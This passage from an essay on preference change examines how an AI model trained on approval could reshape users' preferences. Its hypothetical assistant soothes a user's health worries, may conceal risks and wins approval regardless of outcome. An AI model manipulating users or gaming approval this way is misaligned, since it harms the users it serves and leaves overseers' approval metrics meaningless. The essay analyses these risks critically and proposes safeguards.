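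Harman explains these cases by arguing that what it is reasonable to prefer can change as people's attachments change. Beliefs differ, she argues, because they always aim at the truth. If people expect to believe something later, when they will be at least as well informed, that may be a reason to believe it now. Preferences have no such fixed aim, so expecting to prefer something later need not be a reason to prefer it now.

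Harman still treats expected gladness as evidence that a choice is right, but she lists several things that can defeat this evidence:

- the gladness would be unreasonable
- it would result from misleading evidence
- it would come from love for someone or attachment to them
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become

Alice's approval could fail for at least two of these reasons. The assistant may have misled her about her health, and after months of her new routine she may no longer identify with the person who wanted to keep to the diet. Harman's list excludes more approvals than Carter's. A young mother can be glad to have her child without any warping, missing information or logical error, but her gladness does not show that having the child so early was the better choice.

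L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise a related problem for the common standard that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. If a nudge leads to a transformative experience, a person might endorse whichever outcome she gets, so a government cannot learn from her endorsement which way to nudge her.

Approval can also come from a lack of alternatives. Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences begins with the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If a music service offered almost nothing but jazz, its listeners might come to prefer jazz for a similar reason. Offering them other music again would only partly test this, because the preference might persist out of habit.

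Observers can also easily dismiss someone's preference as adaptive without good grounds. Harman notes that Elizabeth Barnes criticises people who dismiss in this way deaf people's preference for their own lives over hearing ones. Harman does not think these deaf people are mistaken, but she argues that their preference does not settle whether parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant.

### How much approval shows

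An invented example shows how a system can make approval less informative. Suppose that a change in Alice is equally likely to be good or bad for her, by some standard that does not depend on her approval. She approves of 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If she approves of a particular change, the probability that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her approval raises the probability from 50% to 80% because it is four times likelier after a good change than after a bad one. The table compares this with two cases in which the assistant can influence her approval:

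| Assistant's influence on her approval | Approves after a good change | Approves after a bad change | Approves overall | Chance that a change she approves of is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Some | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

In the last case, her approval provides no evidence, because the assistant can get it just as easily after a bad change as after a good one. A company that tracked only her overall approval would see it rise from 50% to 95% and might think the assistant was improving.

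As the assistant's influence over a user grows, her objections can remain informative for longer than her approval. For example, if some influence leads her to object to 10% of good changes and 40% of bad ones, an objection is still four times as likely after a bad change as after a good one, the same ratio as with no influence. Developers could therefore learn more from complaints than from praise, although strong influence would make complaints uninformative too.

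The example assumes that good and bad changes are equally common. If only one in 100 of the changes a system might cause is good, and approval is four times as likely after a good change as after a bad one, an approved change still has a 96% chance of being bad.

### Preferences about preferences

Designers could ask whether Alice wants to like fast food, rather than whether she likes it. The economist David George used a similar distinction to criticise markets for creating desires that people would rather not have. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn such meta-preferences, and they separate several attitudes that are easy to confuse. For example, someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure, wishing she didn't enjoy it, without necessarily wanting to lose the taste in future.

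People also have preferences about what changes their preferences. Ashton and Franklin take this idea from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They suggest that people generally like developing their preferences through their own knowledge and experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but not her wish to be healthy. They accept that a major experience, such as a chronic illness, can change meta-preferences too.

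Alice's case shows how an assistant might gradually change a person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to want. When she first asked for help, fast food might have been a guilty pleasure. By soothing her worries, the assistant led her to what Carroll and colleagues call "guilt-free unhealthy eating". It changed how she felt about wanting fast food as well as how often she ordered it. If asked about her meta-preferences now, she might say she was happy with them.

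Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender could show a user the preferences it has inferred, with examples from her history, so that she can correct any mistakes. If it had wrongly inferred that she likes 1970s musicals, she could say so. This would help if an inference was wrong, but not if it was right because the recommender had given her the taste.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system might change people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) and then change their preferences with permission. How easy this would be is unknown. Designers could ask whether a person approves of her new meta-preferences, but the system could influence that answer too. Their definition allows any number of further levels, and the system could influence the person's answer at each one.

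The answers would probably also become less reliable at higher levels. Many people have an opinion about whether they should want fast food, but few have one about whether they should want to want to want it. Someone asked this might make up an answer on the spot, and the question's wording could easily affect what they say.

Meta-preferences can still be useful. Changing someone's preferences at several levels is probably harder for a system than changing them at one, and developers could treat a conflict between levels as a sign that something had gone wrong. But adding levels can't end the regress. To end it, developers need either a record of what the person wanted before the system influenced her or a standard for judging how her preferences changed.

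### Legitimate value change

Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann on the difficulty of specifying which influence is legitimate. She proposes a standard of the second kind, which focuses on how people's values change rather than on the values they end up with. Roughly, a change is illegitimate to the extent that the process behind it weakens a person's ability to correct how her own values develop. Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate changes, so keeping everyone as they are can't be the answer.

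Suppose Alice's doctor examines her, finds that she has recovered and tells her she can relax her diet. She stops worrying and orders a burger, just as she might if her assistant had soothed her for months. But the doctor's reassurance depends on the test results, and Alice can ask for a second opinion, whereas the assistant would have soothed her whatever the results were. Her worry might have prompted her to reconsider her diet, and the assistant removed it without checking whether she still had reason to worry.

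The standard is hard to apply because a person can be free to change course without wanting to. Alice might be able to restore her original diet settings in two clicks but never want to do it. Bob, once he is a conspiracy theorist, would keep asking for conspiracy theories. But if losing the wish to change always counted as losing the ability, any lasting contentment would look suspicious. Designers would still have to judge how much a system had weakened someone's ability to reconsider.

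A sceptic might object that all preferences come from influence. Alice did not choose the parents, schools and friends who shaped her tastes, so there was never an uninfluenced Alice who could give consent. Feinberg accepts much of this. As Phipps-Morgan explains, he thinks people need a rudimentary character before they can choose a new one, and that others inevitably help to form that first character. A child contributes more to her own character as she matures. Adults can be self-determining despite these influences if they can examine their tastes and change them for reasons of their own.

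The objection shows that outside influence alone does not invalidate consent, but not that all influences are equally acceptable. An influence is more acceptable if it leaves room for the person's own judgement and the influencer does not benefit from a particular answer. Parents, advertisers and religious groups can also fail to meet either condition. Training a system on approval adds a search for whatever wins approval, which can favour methods that bypass a person's judgement, and the system can use those methods on millions of people.

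Children are harder to protect because they may have no earlier opinion to compare with their present one. Chwang points out that children raised in a cult never had a chance to object to its values, but neither did children with an ordinary upbringing. Similarly, prior consent and a record of earlier preferences would be of little help for someone who had used an AI tutor since the age of five, so adults would have to judge the tutor by how it shaped her.

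### Possible safeguards

One way around Paul's problem is to ask people to agree to a process instead of a result. Someone who cannot imagine loving opera may still be able to decide whether to hear a varied selection of it once a week for three months. She could also insist that the music be chosen by a teacher who earns nothing from her later purchases.

But a system may satisfy the description in ways the person did not intend. Alice asked for help with her health, and comforting her when she was worried could look like part of that help. A useful agreement would also have to rule out particular methods, such as failing to mention health risks, and someone would have to check that the assistant was not using them.

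A trial period would let people experience a change before they commit to it, but ending the trial might not restore their earlier preferences. In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of people who had been using it. The trial would also have changed the person who decides whether to continue. Alice could partly guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as failure, such as higher blood pressure. A break before the final decision would give temporary effects time to fade. A trial period would not work for irreversible changes such as having a child.

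People who have not used the assistant could also judge the change, as Odysseus's sailors could act for him because they did not hear the song. The assistant could not win their approval just by soothing Alice. But they would not know from experience what her new life was like, and they might judge it by their own values. Feinberg's threshold of competence is meant to prevent others from overruling her merely because they would choose better. These outside judges might also rely on the assistant's own account of what it did, and they would be hard to find if almost everyone used it. They would be better suited to checking whether the assistant had concealed risks than to deciding what Alice should eat.

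The last safeguard is to have a separate organisation run the consent procedure. It could keep a copy of Alice's original request, choose the wording and timing of any later question, and have no financial interest in her answer. This would stop the assistant from asking her when she was tired, but it would not undo the effects of months of soothing before the question. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding the assistant when she consents, because that reward would be another score it could increase by influencing her.

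Even if developers used the procedure only to decide which versions of the assistant to release, repeated attempts could get a harmful version through. Suppose the procedure wrongly accepts a harmful version 20% of the time. If developers submitted ten harmful versions and the errors were independent, the chance of it accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

With these safeguards, the assistant could wait a week before acting on Alice's new instruction to order fast food. Meanwhile, someone else could ask her and, with her permission, her doctor what had changed. If her health had recovered, the reason for her original request would be gone. If months of soothing had merely stopped her worrying, there would be a good case for the assistant to keep following her original request, and she could still order the burger herself.
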